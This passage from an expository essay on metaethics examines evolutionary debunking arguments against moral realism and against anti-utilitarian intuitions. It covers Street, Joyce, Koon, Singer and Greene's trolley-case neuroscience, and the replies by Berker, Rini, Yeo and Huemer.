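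The realist can say instead that selection favoured people who grasped the moral truth. On this tracking account, our ancestors recognised that their children's lives mattered, looked after them, and so left more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, a value judgement works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, in that it connects a situation with a useful response. Parents who felt they should feed their children fed them, and the children survived whether or not the feeling was correct.

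Street prefers the adaptive link account because it is simpler and clearer. An animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but it is hard to see what would happen to an animal that failed to notice an independent moral truth. The adaptive link account also explains more. Many people now reject the human tendency to treat outsiders worse than group members. We can easily see how this tendency helped our ancestors, but a realist who rejects it can't say that it evolved because outsiders really do matter less. *Debunking Arguments*, a teaching outline, draws a similar contrast with eyesight. Seeing water in a pond is useful only if the water is there, whereas believing that your group is the best can strengthen the group even if the belief is false.

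*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account against its main objections. The account looks most plausible if moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what makes people flourish, because our ancestors could have learned to notice these just as they learned to notice fires. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because we have to use our value judgements to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and selection shaped those judgements too.

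A realist might think that pain, at least, is bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street points out that some patients, after taking certain drugs, report the same sensation but no longer mind it. Suppose a new drug made a patient enjoy it. If the sensation is still pain, it seems odd to insist that it gives her a reason to make it stop. If it is no longer pain because she doesn't dislike it, then the badness of pain depends partly on an attitude. Realists can answer that they only meant that value is independent of people's beliefs about value, and that disliking a sensation is not a belief. This answer lets them keep the claim that pain is bad, but it does not yet explain how evolution could have led us to other moral truths.

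### Why the target is realism

Street assumes that many of our value judgements are true, so she is not asking anyone to stop believing that cruelty is wrong. She asks which theory of value can explain how they came to be true. An antirealist, who thinks that value depends on our attitudes, has an easy explanation. Creatures began to value things because doing so helped them survive, and their valuing these things made them valuable. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we think it is bad and would still think so after considering carefully everything else we value. The antirealist therefore does not need a lucky match between evolution and an independent truth to explain why many of our judgements are true.

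Richard Joyce starts from similar premises but concludes that we should be sceptical about morality. As Kahane reports, Joyce observes that the evolutionary account of our moral beliefs "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true". Biologists can explain the moral sense without assuming that anything was right or wrong in the ancestral environment. Darwin imagined that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would have thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for thinking our moral beliefs true or false. On this view, the surgeon may still be doing wrong, but nobody is justified in thinking so.

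Street and Joyce both think that realism and evolution together lead to scepticism. Street rejects realism to avoid it. Joyce can't, because he thinks realism correctly describes what people mean by moral claims, which is to state requirements that apply to everyone, whatever anyone wants. He suggests that we could keep morality as a useful fiction. This requires reasons that depend on our own aims, which Joyce thinks evolution doesn't undermine. Kahane points out that if realism were the correct account of all reasons for action, the evolutionary argument would discredit those reasons too, including any reason to keep the fiction.

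So the same facts about evolution can lead one person to antirealism and another to scepticism. Which conclusion is better depends largely on what moral claims mean, and biology can't settle that.

### Can reflection correct what evolution gave us?

Street says that natural selection has saturated our values with its influence. Kahane asks whether this applies to all our values, or only to most or many of them. Moral beliefs vary so much across cultures and centuries that evolution is unlikely to explain every one in a straightforward way. If selection explains some much better than others, we should lose more confidence in the ones it explains better, rather than give up all of them.

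Even the standard evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are incomplete. Many writers explain the incest taboo by an inherited aversion to sex with people one grew up with. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, observes that the taboo concerns siblings, not childhood companions, and forbids other people's behaviour as well as one's own. A person's aversion to sex with her own brother does not explain why she condemns Julie and Mark. Cofnas thinks all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how the beliefs could have arisen. He still considers them damaging, because if we can explain our moral beliefs without moral facts, we need not assume that any exist.

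A realist can reply that people also reason about morality. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. We can't fully explain why mathematicians believe there is no largest prime number without mentioning that they understood a proof. If people can recognise good moral reasons, an explanation of their moral beliefs that mentions only natural selection and upbringing would be just as incomplete. Huemer offers some evidence that they can. Many different societies have moved towards liberal values, and he thinks the best explanation is that people came to see that these values are correct.

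Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But she says that we can test value judgements only against other value judgements. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use to correct the rest. Cofnas has another explanation for the spread of liberal values. Many people gain from them, and prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier for people to empathise with each other.

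Street's reply works only if the contamination is widespread. Someone with twelve clocks can find two slow ones by comparing them, but comparison won't help if all twelve are an hour slow. The realist therefore needs some moral judgements that selection did not distort, and a way to identify them. The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because people with very different backgrounds can check the proof about primes and agree that it works, while philosophers have reflected on cases like Transplant for decades and still disagree.

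Kumar and May think all sweeping debunking arguments face a dilemma. If a debunker cites an influence as broad as evolution, either the beliefs she is attacking are not mainly based on it, or basing them on it does not make them unjustified. Street would say that selection affects whatever basis our moral beliefs have. To defend that, she needs to claim that selection distorted nearly all of those beliefs, which is the claim the evidence supports least well.

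### Evidence about our own reliability

In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) tries to strengthen the argument. He imagines humans meeting the Transarcturians, aliens who resemble us in almost every way. Large parts of their planet are untouched forest, and they believe it is wrong to go there. When the humans ask why, the Transarcturians say that these areas are obviously forbidden. The humans find strange plants and huge underground deposits of lead there, but no reason for anyone to stay out.

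They work out that the lead was once radioactive thorium. The radiation did not make the Transarcturians ill, but it could alter the genes they passed on, so selection favoured those who stayed away from the forests. Their descendants inherited a feeling that they ought not to enter them. Koon thinks that once the Transarcturians learn this, they are no longer justified in believing that the forests are forbidden, at least if they take the prohibition to be an independent fact.

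His argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we can judge something, not about the thing itself. If you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you have learned nothing about any particular sum, but you should stop trusting your answers. Koon argues in four steps:

- We have good reason to think that selection gave us a moral sense mainly for a purpose other than forming true moral beliefs, namely cooperation in small groups.
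- If moral realism is true, this history is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable, unless some other faculty can confirm what it tells us.
- No other faculty can do so, because we can't discover what is right by measuring things or doing sums.
- When our independent evidence suggests that a faculty is unreliable, we are no longer justified in holding the beliefs it gives us.

So if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. The same argument does not undermine beliefs based on eyesight, because selection favoured eyes that gave our ancestors an accurate picture of their surroundings.

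Koon's example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because we already make the moral judgement that walking in a forest can't be wrong when it harms nobody. Killing an unwilling patient harms him terribly, so learning the origin of our aversion to it may affect us differently. Koon could answer that harm seems important to us because of the moral sense whose reliability is in doubt, and that trespassing may seem just as important to a Transarcturian.

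### Is there a link between survival and value?

Realists can try to explain why natural selection would have made our moral beliefs fairly reliable even though it did not favour them for being true. They look for a third factor connected both to what selection favoured and to what is morally true. David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg have defended different versions of this reply. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) illustrates it with the link between well-being and survival, which Yeo also mentions. If what is good depends partly on what promotes well-being, selection would have favoured a true belief by favouring people who valued well-being, even though the belief's truth gave them no advantage.

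This avoids the tracking account, since moral facts don't have to cause anything. It also makes the match between evolution and morality less surprising. Koon objects that the realist is relying on her moral sense to show that it is reliable, since she believes that well-being is good because it seems good to her. He compares her to an astrologer who answers critics by saying she has seen in the stars that her horoscopes are accurate. When evidence casts doubt on a faculty, Koon says, we must set aside the judgments it produces while we decide whether to trust it.

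The realist can answer that we also rely on sight when we explain why sight is reliable. We say that selection made our eyes reliable because animals needed to see predators, but we know about predators partly by seeing them. If this is legitimate, she can ask why she may not use moral beliefs in the same way. Koon can reply that nothing in the history of eyesight gives us a reason to distrust it, so we don't need to set aside what we see. They therefore disagree about whether the history of the moral sense gives us a reason to distrust it. If that history shows only that selection favored the moral sense for some reason other than its accuracy, that may not be enough to justify distrust.

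Even if this reply succeeds, it may not help the critic of utilitarianism much. A connection between survival and well-being supports the intuition that well-being is good, which utilitarians share. To support the intuition that the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, the critic would need a third factor connected with rights.

### Do debunkers need moral premises?

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova argues that debunkers can't show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken without assuming something about what morality is like, just as we can't show that a map is inaccurate without knowing something about the land. If a debunker lets us assume that pain is bad and that our children's lives matter, evolution seems to have led us towards the truth. If she lets us assume nothing about morality, we can't tell whether evolution led us towards the truth or away from it,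 so we have no reason to think that our moral beliefs are right or that they are wrong.

Koon replies that we often learn that we are unreliable about a subject without assuming anything about it. If you discover that you chose one of your beliefs by spinning a roulette wheel, you should abandon it, whatever it is about. He argues that the evolution of our moral sense resembled roulette in important ways.

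Vavova could answer that we expect a roulette belief to be false only because we expect most possible answers to be false. When Street says that our values are probably off track, she similarly assumes that the correct values are a small part of a huge range, which is a modest assumption about morality.

To show that an intuition is worthless for testing theories, though, the debunker only has to show that people are just as likely to have it when it is false as when it is true, not that it is probably false. A juror who decides by tossing a coin will be right half the time, but her verdict is still worthless as evidence. Vavova's objection is therefore better as a defense of our moral beliefs against the charge of error than as an argument that our intuitions are good evidence. But the debunker still has to defend the claim that the two probabilities are equal, which anyone who believes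 in a third factor will deny.

### The charge of self-defeat

Debunking arguments use premises about what we ought to believe, for example that we should not trust a faculty if we have evidence that it is unreliable. Critics including Vavova and Selim Berker point out that natural selection also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason for belief. If it is mysterious how evolution could have led us to independent truths about right and wrong, it seems equally mysterious how it could have led us to such truths about evidence. In that case, a successful debunking argument would remove our justification for one of its own premises.

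Koon replies that the objection lacks empirical support, since it assumes that evolution undermines our judgements about evidence as much as our moral judgements. He also says that it would protect moral beliefs we should doubt. Suppose you learn that a drug has damaged your ability to reason about any question of what people should do or believe. If the objection were sound, you could keep trusting your moral beliefs, because you could no longer trust the principle that requires you to give them up. But it seems obvious that you should trust them less.

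Koon's third answer is that the argument conflicts with itself only if the debunker is a realist about reasons for belief. The debunker could say that these reasons also depend on our attitudes, and Street thinks her own dilemma probably extends to them. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a lecture handout, describes the common reaction that this is "crazy talk". Many people can accept that what we have reason to do depends on what we care about, but not that whether the evidence supports evolution depends on it too.

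The charge is therefore most serious for someone who is a realist about evidence but a sceptic about morality. She has to show that the two evolutionary histories differ. She might argue that selection favoured good reasoning because people who misjudged the evidence about predators got eaten. But this shows only that selection favoured habits of reasoning that led to true beliefs about predators, not that it gave us true beliefs about what we ought to believe.

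### Does evolution matter to the argument?

In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Klenk (2017) argues that evolution is not essential to Street's argument. He considers realists who think that moral facts are not natural facts and have no effects on anything, and who therefore never claimed that these facts cause our moral beliefs. They think we know moral truths in some other way, perhaps by rational intuition. Learning that natural selection, or anything else, caused our moral beliefs does not show that we cannot know moral truths this way.

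To rule it out, the debunker has to ask how anyone could have reliable beliefs about facts that have no effects. Paul Benacerraf asked a similar question about numbers, and Hartry Field later reformulated it without assuming that knowledge requires a causal connection. If realists can't answer the question, they have a problem even if humans did not evolve. If they can, Klenk thinks, facts about evolution will not give them a reason to doubt all their moral beliefs. He adds that debunkers who try to make evolution essential to their argument end up with one that either defeats itself or discredits only some moral beliefs.

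Street comes close to agreeing. At the end of her article, she says her dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian, and that any good scientific explanation of our value judgements would raise the same problem for realists. But facts about our history may still matter to other kinds of realist. Someone who thinks moral facts are natural facts that have effects has to say whether those effects shaped our moral sense, which is partly a question about the past.

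Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, does make our history essential. He thinks debunkers have focused too much on why natural selection favoured moral beliefs. Biologists distinguish such ultimate causes from the proximate causes that operate during an animal's life, and a behaviour can have both. A bird may remove empty eggshells from its nest because this protected its ancestors' chicks, and also because it can see the white lining. Similarly, even if selection favoured condemning cruelty because condemnation kept groups together, someone today may condemn cruelty because she sees what is wrong with it.

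Mogensen is more worried about accidents of ancestry. Whales have horizontal tail flukes, unlike the vertical tail fins of fish, because they descend from land mammals whose spines bent up and down when they ran. Horizontal flukes are no better for swimming. If our moral outlook similarly depends on our ancestry, then creatures with a different ancestry could have reasoned as carefully as we do and reached different moral views. Mogensen connects this with the question of how we should respond to disagreement. If we have no independent reason to think our starting point is better than theirs, it seems arbitrary to prefer our own.

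Mogensen's argument would not affect all intuitions equally. Almost any animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants, so the intuition that pain is bad depends less on our particular ancestry than our views about family or sex do. Street's argument applies to both kinds of intuition. Even where it applies, Mogensen's argument may weaken intuitions less than Street's does. As Yeo's calculation showed, learning that we might easily have lacked an intuition weakens it less than learning that we might well have had it even if it were false. To weaken our intuitions further, Mogensen would have to show that the creatures who disagree with us are as well placed to judge as we are, which is hard to establish about creatures who never existed.

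### What would be left if the argument succeeded?

If moral realism is true and evolution makes all our moral intuitions worthless as evidence, the intuition about Transplant would no longer count against utilitarianism. The undecided person in the worked example, whose confidence in the theory had fallen to 0.25, should then go back to 0.5.

But she needs some reason for starting at 0.5. Presumably she found it plausible that suffering is bad and that everyone's suffering matters, but these are also intuitions, so she can no longer use them. Kahane points out that utilitarianism is empty without an account of well-being, and that the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by evolution. A utilitarian who uses the general argument against Transplant therefore loses the evidence for her own theory. We could still reject a moral theory for contradicting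 itself or for getting the facts wrong. To do more than that, we would need something like Hare's attempt to derive morality from logic, and Munzer gives good reasons to think that Hare relied on an intuition.

Someone who thinks morality depends on our attitudes can keep using intuitions. On one such view, which Street uses as an illustration, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she did in reflective equilibrium. Her intuitions are then part of what makes the judgement true, and it doesn't matter that evolution gave them to her. If a man likes olives because his mother served them every day, his upbringing is no evidence that he is wrong about liking them. For this reason, Kahane says, a critic of utilitarianism who rejected realism, like Bernard Williams, need not be impressed when Singer or Greene appeals to evolution. Kahane also notes that, oddly, a person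 who became a realist might have to change her mind about what is right without learning anything new about any moral question.

On this view, people can still have mistaken intuitions. Someone who feels that outsiders matter less may give up that intuition if she finds that it conflicts with other things she values more. If people object to the surgeon only because they confuse his operation with ordinary murders, their objection may disappear once they see the difference. So the utilitarian's original explanation of Transplant would still be worth investigating, even though the appeal to evolution would have no force. But if the utilitarian's critic understood the case perfectly and still could not accept the operation, it would be wrong by the critic's standards. The utilitarian might reach a different reflective equilibrium in which it was permissible, and there would be no further fact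 about which of them was right.

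## Can some moral intuitions be discounted and others kept?

A utilitarian who uses evolution to discredit every moral intuition also discredits her own belief that suffering is bad. She would do better with a selective argument that discredits the intuition about Transplant but not that belief. Singer (2005) proposes one in *Ethics and Intuitions*. He thinks people object to killing one person to save five because of quick emotional reactions inherited from ancestors who lived in small groups. He thinks the judgement that five deaths are worse than one comes from reasoning, so we can keep it.

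Singer relies on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who scanned people's brains while they thought about trolleys and who later defended utilitarianism himself.

### Pushing and switching

Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the usual verdicts on both Switch and Footbridge. One candidate is that we may not use a person merely as a means. In Footbridge, the man's body would stop the trolley, whereas in Switch, the bystander would save the five even if the side track were empty.

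Singer answers with a case known as Loop, in which a very large man is lying on a side track that curves back to the main line. A trolley turned onto this track will kill him, but his body will stop it before it reaches the five. Turning the trolley uses him as a means, yet most people think it would be right. Other proposed principles face similar counterexamples, and Singer concludes that there is very probably no moral difference between pushing and switching.

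Greene asked instead why people have the two intuitions. He suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death with bare hands produces a strong negative emotion, so people immediately say it is wrong. The thought of throwing a switch produces a weaker emotion, so they fall back on the principle of minimising harm.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) sets out the dual-process theory behind this suggestion. In Greene's terms, an emotional process uses mental representations that directly push a person towards or away from an action, while a "cognitive" process uses neutral representations, which trigger no particular response. Emotional processes are fast and specialised. Cognitive processes are slower and more flexible, and people also use them outside ethics for things like abstract reasoning and self-control. Greene hypothesises that emotional processes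 drive typically deontological judgements, such as the judgement that we may not push the man, that cognitive processes drive typically consequentialist ones, and that the two compete to determine a person's verdict.

### The brain scans

In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Greene and his colleagues reported two experiments using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows how active different parts of the brain are. Participants read dilemmas and said whether an action was "appropriate". Some dilemmas were "personal", like Footbridge, and others were "impersonal", like one in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workmen and towards one. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that neuroscientists associate with emotion, such as the posterior cingulate cortex, while impersonal dilemmas produced more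 in areas they associate with reasoning, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

Greene also predicted that people who approved of pushing would take longer to answer, because they would have to overcome their emotions. Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, compares this delay to the one that can occur when people name the colour of a printed word. If the word "green" appears in red ink, the urge to read it can delay the correct answer, "red". People who approved of personal harms that saved more lives did take longer than people who disapproved. Singer infers that those who approved felt the same aversion as everyone else and then used reasoning to overcome it.

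The response times turned out to be weak evidence. In 2009, McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them and found that a few dilemmas had produced the difference. Nearly everybody quickly rejected the harmful act in these dilemmas, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. We can learn little from this about how people decide against pushing the man in Footbridge.

Greene's theory has other support. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues linked difficult personal dilemmas to activity in brain areas involved in abstract reasoning and cognitive control. These areas were more active before people gave utilitarian answers. Since scans show only correlations, Greene's group later gave participants a second mental task while they considered the dilemmas. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgements but not their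 others, as we would expect if only the utilitarian ones needed deliberate thought.

Berker points out some gaps between the experiments and the theory. All the published studies he discusses used cases about the trolley's driver rather than Thomson's bystander. Some philosophers think this difference matters, including Thomson, who had decided by 2008 that the driver may turn the trolley but a bystander may not. Greene also uses different tests for his two categories. He calls a judgement characteristically consequentialist if a basic consequentialist principle easily justifies it, but characteristically deontological only if deontologists typically favour its verdict. The judgement that the driver may turn the trolley therefore counts as consequentialist, even though nearly all deontologists agree with it. Someone who makes this judgement may be thinking about redirecting an existing threat,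 as Thomson did in 1985, rather than minimising harm.

### Does emotion make a judgement unreliable?

Even if Greene is right about the causes, we need a further premise to conclude that the intuition about Footbridge is bad evidence. One option is that emotions distort judgement. If a man says he saw a UFO, we stop taking him seriously when we learn he was drunk, and perhaps we should treat strong emotion the same way. Tersman also considers the hunches of an experienced mountain guide, which are worth trusting on the mountain but not in the Australian bush. Our inherited reactions to violence may likewise be unreliable when we think about trolleys.

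Tersman finds this argument weak because we can find out how often the guide is right, but we have no comparable way to check moral judgements against the moral truth. Emotions can also help, since someone without empathy may fail to notice whose interests are at stake. He thinks the best version of the argument is that a strong aversion makes a verdict hard to question, so people may overlook something relevant. That gives us a reason to think longer about Footbridge, but many people have thought about it for years and still believe it would be wrong to push the man.

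Some of Singer's own evidence also suggests that emotion is useful. He describes Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his brain. Gage could reason and speak as well as before, but he became antisocial and could not keep a job. Modern patients with similar damage react less than other people to scenes of death and injury, and they break moral and social rules more often. Two who suffered the damage early in life lied, stole and attacked people without remorse. These patients' moral judgements might still have been sound, since the evidence is about their conduct, but it hardly suggests that people would see moral questions more clearly if they felt less.

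Later research has also made the emotional system look less rigid. Kumar and May cite work suggesting that people's moral feelings adjust to their circumstances through sophisticated learning mechanisms. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks such feelings can reflect knowledge that we can't easily put into words. On his account, our aversion to what Julie and Mark did may be a response to the harm that incest regularly causes, which they escaped only by luck. A utilitarian could say much the same about Transplant, where people may sense the usual dangers of such killings. This would explain the intuition as a sensible response to ordinary risks, much as Hare did, without having to claim that emotion is unreliable.

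### Is the difference morally irrelevant?

Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. Humans therefore evolved strong reactions to close-up violence, but had no opportunity to evolve reactions to railway switches. In Singer's view, it doesn't matter morally whether a killer used a method that was possible a million years ago or one that became possible two hundred years ago.

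Tersman objects that this confuses explaining why people have an intuition with explaining why it is true. The age of the method may explain why people recoil from pushing, but nobody claims that pushing is wrong because the method is old. Some other difference between the cases could still matter.

Tersman thinks Singer has a better argument available, which is that we can explain why people judge the two cases differently without assuming that the cases differ morally. He compares this to the trial over the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Palme's widow picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, and a court convicted him. An appeal court acquitted him after finding that she had received information pointing towards him before the line-up. Even if Pettersson was guilty, the appeal court had a reason to give her identification less weight. But this argument is close to Harman's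 about moral observations, and it is hard to apply only to the intuitions that trouble utilitarians. Tersman argues that it leads to a general scepticism about whether we can argue rationally about ethics.

Greene has a narrower argument that doesn't depend on evolution. He suggests that people treat harm as worse when the agent's own muscles directly deliver the force that hurts the victim, which he calls "personal force". This seems morally irrelevant. If people object to pushing the man only because it involves muscle power, they are making a mistake, regardless of which part of the brain produces the objection.

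Berker thinks neuroscience doesn't help us decide which moral intuitions to discount. Some arguments infer that an intuition is unreliable because it is emotional or evolved, but he says this doesn't follow. Arguments that an intuition responds to a morally irrelevant factor are better, but they depend on a moral judgement about what is relevant. For example, you don't need a brain scan if you already believe that muscle power makes no moral difference, and a scan can't show that you are wrong if you believe it does.

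Berker seems right about the scans, but psychology can still help, because people often don't know what they are responding to. Yeo observes in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* that even when we agree that a certain kind of judgement is flawed, we need evidence that a particular judgement is of that kind. To find out whether muscle power explains the verdict on Footbridge, a psychologist could ask people about a bystander who drops the man through a trapdoor by pressing a distant button. If they approved of that, it would support Greene's explanation.

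According to Kumar and May, Greene accepts that personal force substantially affects people's judgements only in combination with other features. People object most to harm that is active, personal and intended as a means to an end, which Greene calls prototypically violent. Prototypical violence describes what people are responding to better than personal force alone, but it is much less obviously morally irrelevant, since it resembles the crime of battery.

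Kumar and May also warn that we can make a relevant difference look irrelevant by redescribing it. Suppose one person lets a companion starve by refusing to share scarce food, and another tortures someone to death with modern equipment. We could say the only difference is that one killing was possible a million years ago and the other wasn't, but that would leave out everything that matters.

In Transplant, the surgeon cuts up his patient by hand, so Greene's explanation could apply. But suppose a machine would painlessly kill the sleeping patient and remove his organs if the surgeon pressed a button in another room. The surgeon would use no more force than the bystander at the switch, yet it would presumably still seem wrong to press the button. The sheriff who frames an innocent man doesn't have to touch him either. A utilitarian who wants to explain away these intuitions has to point to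 something other than physical force, such as the intention to use someone's death as a means. Her critic will reply that this feature is what makes the acts wrong.

### Does the argument also discredit utilitarianism?

Kumar and May quote Kahane's view that evolutionary debunking can't have "a legitimate piecemeal use in normative debate". Kahane thinks that if such arguments work at all, they undermine far more of our values than the debunker wants to give up. The obvious example is the belief that pain is bad, which natural selection explains at least as well as it explains our reaction to Footbridge.

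Singer replies that some of the intuitions behind utilitarianism don't look like products of evolution. Hume wrote that people feel no love for mankind "merely as such", apart from their love for relatives, for people with good qualities and for those who have done them favours. Singer thinks this is because selection between species is too slow and rare to have given us concern for every human being. So when we judge that five strangers' deaths are worse than one, we are probably not relying on an inherited feeling. Singer suggests that this judgment is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later used a similar contrast to debunk egoism, arguing that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves but doesn't seem to explain impartial benevolence.

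Impartiality may be an exception, but utilitarianism needs more than impartiality. Sidgwick's axiom requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To conclude that we should relieve suffering, we also need the belief that suffering is bad, and that belief is not an exception. Singer could answer that we know pain is bad from feeling it, not from an inherited tendency to think so. But a critic could say that she sees just as directly that the young man's organs are not the surgeon's to take. Singer would then need to explain why only the first is an insight.

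The fact that natural selection can't explain an intuition also doesn't show that the intuition is rational. Singer himself suggests that many people's intuitions about abortion and suicide are left over from nearly two thousand years of Christianity. Christians have taught people to love their neighbours as themselves for just as long, so culture may partly explain why impartiality seems right to us. Singer wants to separate judgements with a rational basis from those we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history, but he admits that it is hard even to say what a rational basis would be.

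The critic can accept that five deaths are worse than one, and deny only that we may always kill one person to prevent five deaths. Singer concludes that we should push the man because five deaths are worse and he sees no morally relevant difference between pushing the man and flipping the switch. The critic disputes that second premise, and the rational intuition that five deaths are worse than one doesn't settle it.

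### Do we need moral judgements to test moral judgements?

The philosopher Regina Rini thinks selective debunking faces a deeper problem. To show that a process produces unreliable moral judgements, we have to rely on other moral judgements, and we then need to know whether those are reliable too.

Yeo explains her objection with an argument about Loop. Experimenters found that people's verdicts on Loop depended on whether they had just read another trolley case. Suppose this was not because they had learned something from the other case. The argument is then:

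- Verdicts on Loop vary with the order in which people read the cases.
- The moral truth about a case doesn't vary with the order in which people read it.
- So verdicts on Loop are not a reliable guide to the moral truth.

Rini asks how we know the second premise. She thinks we generalise from examples, such as our refusal to accept that breaking a particular promise is wrong if we read about it first but permissible if we read about it second. But these are also moral judgements. If they resemble the verdicts on Loop, we should check that the process behind them is reliable, which requires further moral judgements, and so we never reach a set we are entitled to trust. She compares this to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, which seems to require that we can recognise them ourselves.

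Yeo replies that we can test the cat without looking at any spiders. Suppose someone hides a spider in one box and a ball of dust in another, and doesn't tell us which is which. The cat can see into both boxes, and we know it always pounces when it thinks it sees a spider. If it pounces on each box about half the time, it is bad at recognising spiders. We only have to assume that the spider and the dust stay where they are. In the same way, we can criticise the verdicts on Loop if we assume that the moral truth stays the same when the order changes. Yeo thinks this assumption is part of our concept of morality. When someone's judgement of an act changes with the order, we reject the judgement rather than treat it as possible evidence that the moral truth has changed too.

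The judgements we rely on may also be free of the flaw we are investigating. Yeo cites an experiment in which verdicts on Footbridge did not change with the order of the cases. This helps Yeo answer Rini, but it is awkward for Singer, because the Footbridge intuition is the one he most wants to discard.

Yeo adds that some debunking could survive even if Rini is right that doubt spreads back to the argument's own premise. Suppose we become 0.1 units more justified in believing that moral truth doesn't depend on order. Let D be how much each unit of support for that premise reduces our justification for trusting the verdicts on Loop. Let S be how far doubt about those verdicts spreads to the judgements behind the premise, and let B be how strongly the premise depends on those judgements. All three lie between 0 and 1. After the doubt has come back round to the premise, the increase that remains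 is:

0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B)

If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the premise keeps 0.065 of its 0.1 increase. It would lose the whole increase only if D, S and B were all 1.

Yeo proposes, as a rough test, that a debunking argument works when we have enough reason to trust the judgements it relies on, and more reason to trust them than the judgements it attacks. The argument about order passes, because hardly anyone thinks that reading order affects right and wrong. Singer's argument does worse because it relies on the judgement that pushing and switching are morally alike, and many people are at least as confident that the two differ morally.

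### Sorting intuitions by signs of bias

Huemer agrees that many intuitions are unreliable, but he doesn't think we need a single test to identify them. He compares us to a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two give the same license plate number for the getaway car, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses must be wrong, but the detective can be confident in the repeated number, because the chance that two would guess the same wrong number is about one in 145 million. Similarly, even if only a third of our moral intuitions are accurate, we might identify the accurate ones by how well they fit together.

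This works only if the witnesses haven't talked to each other. Intuitions can also agree because the same upbringing or the same evolutionary pressure produced them, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence. Huemer therefore combines the search for agreement with checks for particular kinds of bias:

- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, and give no single intuition great weight.
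- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that are specific to your own culture, or that praise your society's practices and condemn other people's.
- Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour that would help people reproduce, especially if they don't fit with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour yourself.

The intuition about Transplant does fairly well on this list. It fits with other intuitions, such as the one about the sheriff, and it doesn't depend on belonging to a particular society. It doesn't obviously favour the person who has it. If you didn't know which of the six people you would be, you would be five times as likely to need an organ as to lose yours, although healthy readers may picture themselves as the victim. The intuition's weakest point is its likely evolutionary origin. The case also arouses strong emotions, which Huemer considers another source of bias.

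Huemer expects the checks to lead to large revisions elsewhere. He thinks we should reject most of conventional sexual morality, because attitudes to sex are emotional, vary between cultures and often have an obvious evolutionary explanation. He also discusses Singer's defence of infanticide in some circumstances. Singer argues that we feel protective towards babies because of evolution and their cute appearance, and points out that Plato and Aristotle approved of killing deformed infants. But evolution and cuteness would explain our concern for any baby, including the intuition that we should feed a hungry one. These explanations can justify looking for further reasons to protect babies, but they don't show which of our protective intuitions are mistaken.

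Philosophers also disagree about whether to trust intuitions about cases or about general principles. Huemer thinks cases are more likely to trigger emotional and cultural biases, but that we are more likely to forget exceptions when we consider general principles. For example, it seems plausible, but is not always true, that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. If two assassins shoot at an informer and the first bullet to arrive kills him, that shot caused his death, even though the other bullet would have killed him anyway.

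This warning applies to utilitarianism. The principle that the right act is always the one with the best consequences can seem obvious when we think only of doctors handing out medicine or governments building hospitals. The critic can say that Transplant undermines this principle just as Lefty and Righty undermined the principle about causes. So a utilitarian can't dismiss the critic's intuition just because it is about a particular case.

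Huemer puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, which don't call anything good or bad but only restrict how our judgements can fit together. One is that anything better than the better of two options must also be better than the worse one. It is hard to see how emotion or self-interest would make us believe this. Formal intuitions can't produce a moral theory, but they might help us choose between theories. Suppose someone holds that it is wrong to harm one person in a certain way in order to give another a slightly greater benefit, and that two available acts both involve this kind of harm:

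| What is done | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Act 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

A defender of rights holds that each act is wrong, but doing both leaves Ann and Ben better off. This conflicts with the formal intuition that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. Huemer suggests that conflicts like this could favour consequentialism, but he leaves the question open. The defender of rights can reply that neither act is the sort of harm she meant if the other makes up for it. In Transplant nothing makes up for the young man's death, so she can revise her principle to handle the case of Ann and Ben without changing her mind about the surgeon.

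### Comparing similar cases

Kumar and May think debunkers should challenge pairs of judgements, because experiments are much better at showing why people judge two similar cases differently than at showing why they hold a large class of moral beliefs. If people judge the two cases differently because of a morally irrelevant difference, they are not justified in keeping both judgements.

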